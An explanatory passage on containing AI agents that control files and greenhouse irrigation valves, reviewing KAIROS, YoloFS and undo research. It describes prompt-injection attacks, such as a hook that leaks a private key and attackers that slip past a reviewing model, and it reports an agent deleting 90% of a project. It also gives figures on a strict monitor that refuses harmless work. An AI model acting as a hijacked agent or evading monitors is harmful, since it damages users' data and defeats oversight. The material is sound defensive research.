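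YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other one. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, but they remained uncommitted, so the user could still reject them. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to notice. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of user interactions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, with nearly the same success rate.

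No user is in the greenhouse at six in the morning. Its software could automatically commit any change to the agent's memory that adds one short note and deletes nothing, and hold all other changes for the owner to review. A false note that met these conditions would still be committed.

Undoing changes after they take effect is harder, because other programs may have used the same files since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports tests in which restoring a whole file from a snapshot also erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's. If the greenhouse owner restored a shared log at noon to its 6 a.m. state, six hours of readings would disappear. It is safer to restore a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did.

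*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and none reported how often recovery succeeded.

### How KAIROS postpones a decision

Wang and Zheng suggest that Sandlock could hold outgoing web requests, as it holds file changes, until the host accepts the agent's work. The system built in *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) does this with a type of transaction, in which a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

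In one example, an agent follows an online guide to set up a software project. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block normal work. This hook tries to send out a private key when it runs. A monitor that had to decide whether to allow the hook at installation would not yet have that evidence.

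KAIROS runs the agent in a microVM and puts a monitor on the host, where every file change to the working folder and every network request must pass. The monitor handles each one in this order:

1. If one of the owner's rules forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. If the values that control the action, such as its destination, come from a trusted source, and its data may go to that destination, the monitor releases it.
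3. Otherwise, the monitor defers the decision.

The monitor puts a deferred file change in a copy-on-write layer. It holds a deferred request that would change something elsewhere, and gives the agent a stand-in reply so it can continue. If the agent needs the real answer, for example to read a web page, the decision has to come before the request is sent.

A second language model or a person then decides whether to release the deferred actions, using the original task and the record of what the agent did next. In the example, the monitor refuses to send the key, and the second model discards the hook based on that evidence. The second model can release only deferred actions, so an attacker who deceives it cannot use it to override a refusal.

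### What the KAIROS tests found

Hempel and colleagues used three sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo has 629 injection cases in banking, travel, messaging and office work. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its injections to get past the defence.

| Test | Successful attacks without KAIROS | Successful attacks with KAIROS | Harmless tasks completed without KAIROS | Harmless tasks completed with KAIROS |
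|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The CaMeL defence fixes the agent's program before the agent reads untrusted data. On AgentDojo, it allowed 0.2% of attacks but completed only 38.0% of harmless tasks. KAIROS allowed slightly more attacks and completed many more harmless tasks. Most of its security came from the fixed policy, which also released 83% of the actions in harmless runs without consulting the second model.

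The remaining AutoDojo attacks succeeded when the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the second model treated the attacker's instructions in it as the user's own. Holding back actions also disrupted longer tasks. When AgentDyn's tasks contained injections, KAIROS completed 37.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent.

The benchmarks simulate tools in memory, so they did not test the microVM. Hempel and colleagues connected KAIROS to them through an adapter that gave the monitor each tool's name and arguments. A monitor at the real boundary receives only file operations and network requests, which reveal less about an action's purpose. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the decision method than for the complete system. The method also assumes that a hijacked agent does not disguise values, for instance by encoding a password.

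In separate speed tests, the boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request. On a small board, the second model's memory use is a bigger problem than these delays. The smallest one tested had 9 billion parameters, which would take 4.5 GB at 4 bits each, more than a 4 GB board has. The greenhouse monitor would have to consult a hosted model or wait for the owner.

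### Why physical actions differ

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state: a full record of that state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Watering fails the second condition because nobody can take the water back out of the soil.

Undo systems for software make the same exception. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's files but cannot reverse a network request, and the greenhouse sends each valve command over the network. In *CoAgent* (2026), the ToolSmith component builds tools on request and includes a reverse step where one exists. Tools without one, such as those that send mail or make a payment, carry the label "unrecoverable", and the system delays their use until conflicting work by other agents can no longer force an undo. Closing a valve does not fully reverse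 opening it, because it stops the flow but does not recover the water already released.

Holding a valve command before release can prevent harm, but it can also mislead the agent. The agent receives a stand-in reply that the valve has opened while the soil sensor shows no change, so it might conclude that the valve is stuck and send more commands. Once the command is released, a monitor may be too slow to cancel it, as with the fast relays in the home-automation study. The greenhouse needs a limit that already applies when the command arrives.

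### Limiting the water

Suppose the greenhouse agent opens the valve to one bed and leaves it open for 12 hours. It might have misread the log or followed an injected instruction. At an illustrative flow of 10 litres a minute, the bed receives

12 × 60 × 10 = 7,200 litres.

The separate valve controller rejects any command to open the valve for more than five minutes, which is 50 litres at this flow. Without a daily limit, the agent could still release almost the same 7,200 litres by sending 144 five-minute commands in a row. The controller therefore also limits each bed to 20 minutes a day, or 200 litres.

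| Limits in the controller | Volume at risk for one bed in 12 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 7,200 litres |
| Five minutes per opening | Almost 7,200 litres |
| Five minutes per opening and 200 litres a day | 200 litres |

The two limits together reduce the volume at risk by 97%. The controller should count the water used over any 24-hour period instead of each calendar day. Otherwise, the agent could use one day's allowance in the evening and the next day's in the morning, which would total 400 litres in about 12 hours.

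A limit in minutes controls the volume only if the flow stays constant. If a pipe split and the flow rose to 30 litres a minute, 20 minutes would release 600 litres. A flow meter wired to the controller could stop the water at 200 litres. The time limit should remain, because a broken meter may read zero.

A valve can also stay open after the controller tells it to close. In a forum post, *Cameras to watch Sprinklers to confirm that the water is actually off*, a user reports losing 10,000 gallons over 14 hours this way. The figure is one person's estimate, but no limit on commands can prevent this kind of fault. The greenhouse could have a second valve on the main pipe, which the controller would close if the meter detected flow when every bed should be off.

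If the controller loses power, a latching valve stays in its last position, so it could remain open. A non-latching valve that needs power to stay open would close. ESPHome's *Sprinkler Controller*, ready-made valve software for microcontrollers, supports both types.

An upper limit also doesn't protect a bed from getting too little water. The controller starts its basic schedule if no command arrives for a day, but a hijacked agent could prevent this by opening the valve for one second every day. The controller should instead start the schedule when a bed has received less than a set amount, such as 50 litres in 24 hours.

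### Trying a command on a simulated copy

Even 200 litres of water could harm a bed that is already wet. A digital twin, a software model kept up to date with data from the real device, can help by predicting a command's effect. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) uses one as a live simulator to check an agent's control actions.

*Securing Agentic AI in IoT Systems* (Kumi, Lomotey and Deters, 2025) describes a gateway that runs an agent's device commands through a digital twin. The agent must also publish its plan and justify each step. A proxy near the agent checks and signs requests, and another near the devices enforces shared rules. The gateway runs its filters as Wasm modules in Wasmtime, and operators can replace the filters without stopping the gateway.

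In tests with 1,000 requests and up to 10 simultaneous clients, the median delay was below 0.8 seconds. On one small cloud server, the gateway behaved predictably with up to 100 clients and became overloaded above 200. These delays would not matter for watering, but the speed tests do not show how many harmful commands the twin would catch.

In the greenhouse, suppose the twin predicts that a four-minute opening raises soil moisture by 5 percentage points, and the owner sets a maximum of 70%. If the soil is at 68%, the twin predicts 73% and the gateway rejects the command. If a faulty or forged sensor reports 40% instead, the twin predicts 45% and the gateway allows it. The controller's fixed limits still apply because they do not depend on the moisture reading.

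### What tight limits cost

Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version of KAIROS that refused every action the policy could not approve on its own. On AgentDojo, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable improvement in security.

Sending uncertain actions to a person for approval avoids some refusals, but gives that person more requests to review. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to recorded agent runs. In all 29 attacks where the harmful action could be identified, the rules would have stopped it for approval. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes, would have stopped it in 18. The other 11 were caught because the rules treat visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have produced 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. The replay did not measure how people would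 respond to those requests, and users who approve 93% of them might approve harmful actions too.

In the greenhouse, a refusal can damage the crop. If a bed needs 300 litres a day during a heatwave, the 200-litre limit leaves it 100 litres short. Raising the limit permanently would solve this, but would put another 100 litres per bed at risk every day, or 36,500 litres a year. Raising it for three days would put only another 300 litres per bed at risk.

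Exceptions can outlast their purpose. One user in Zhong and colleagues' study turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. To avoid this, the greenhouse controller could have a physical switch that raises the limit to 300 litres and resets after three days. A hijacked agent could not press the switch, though the owner would have to walk to the greenhouse to use it.
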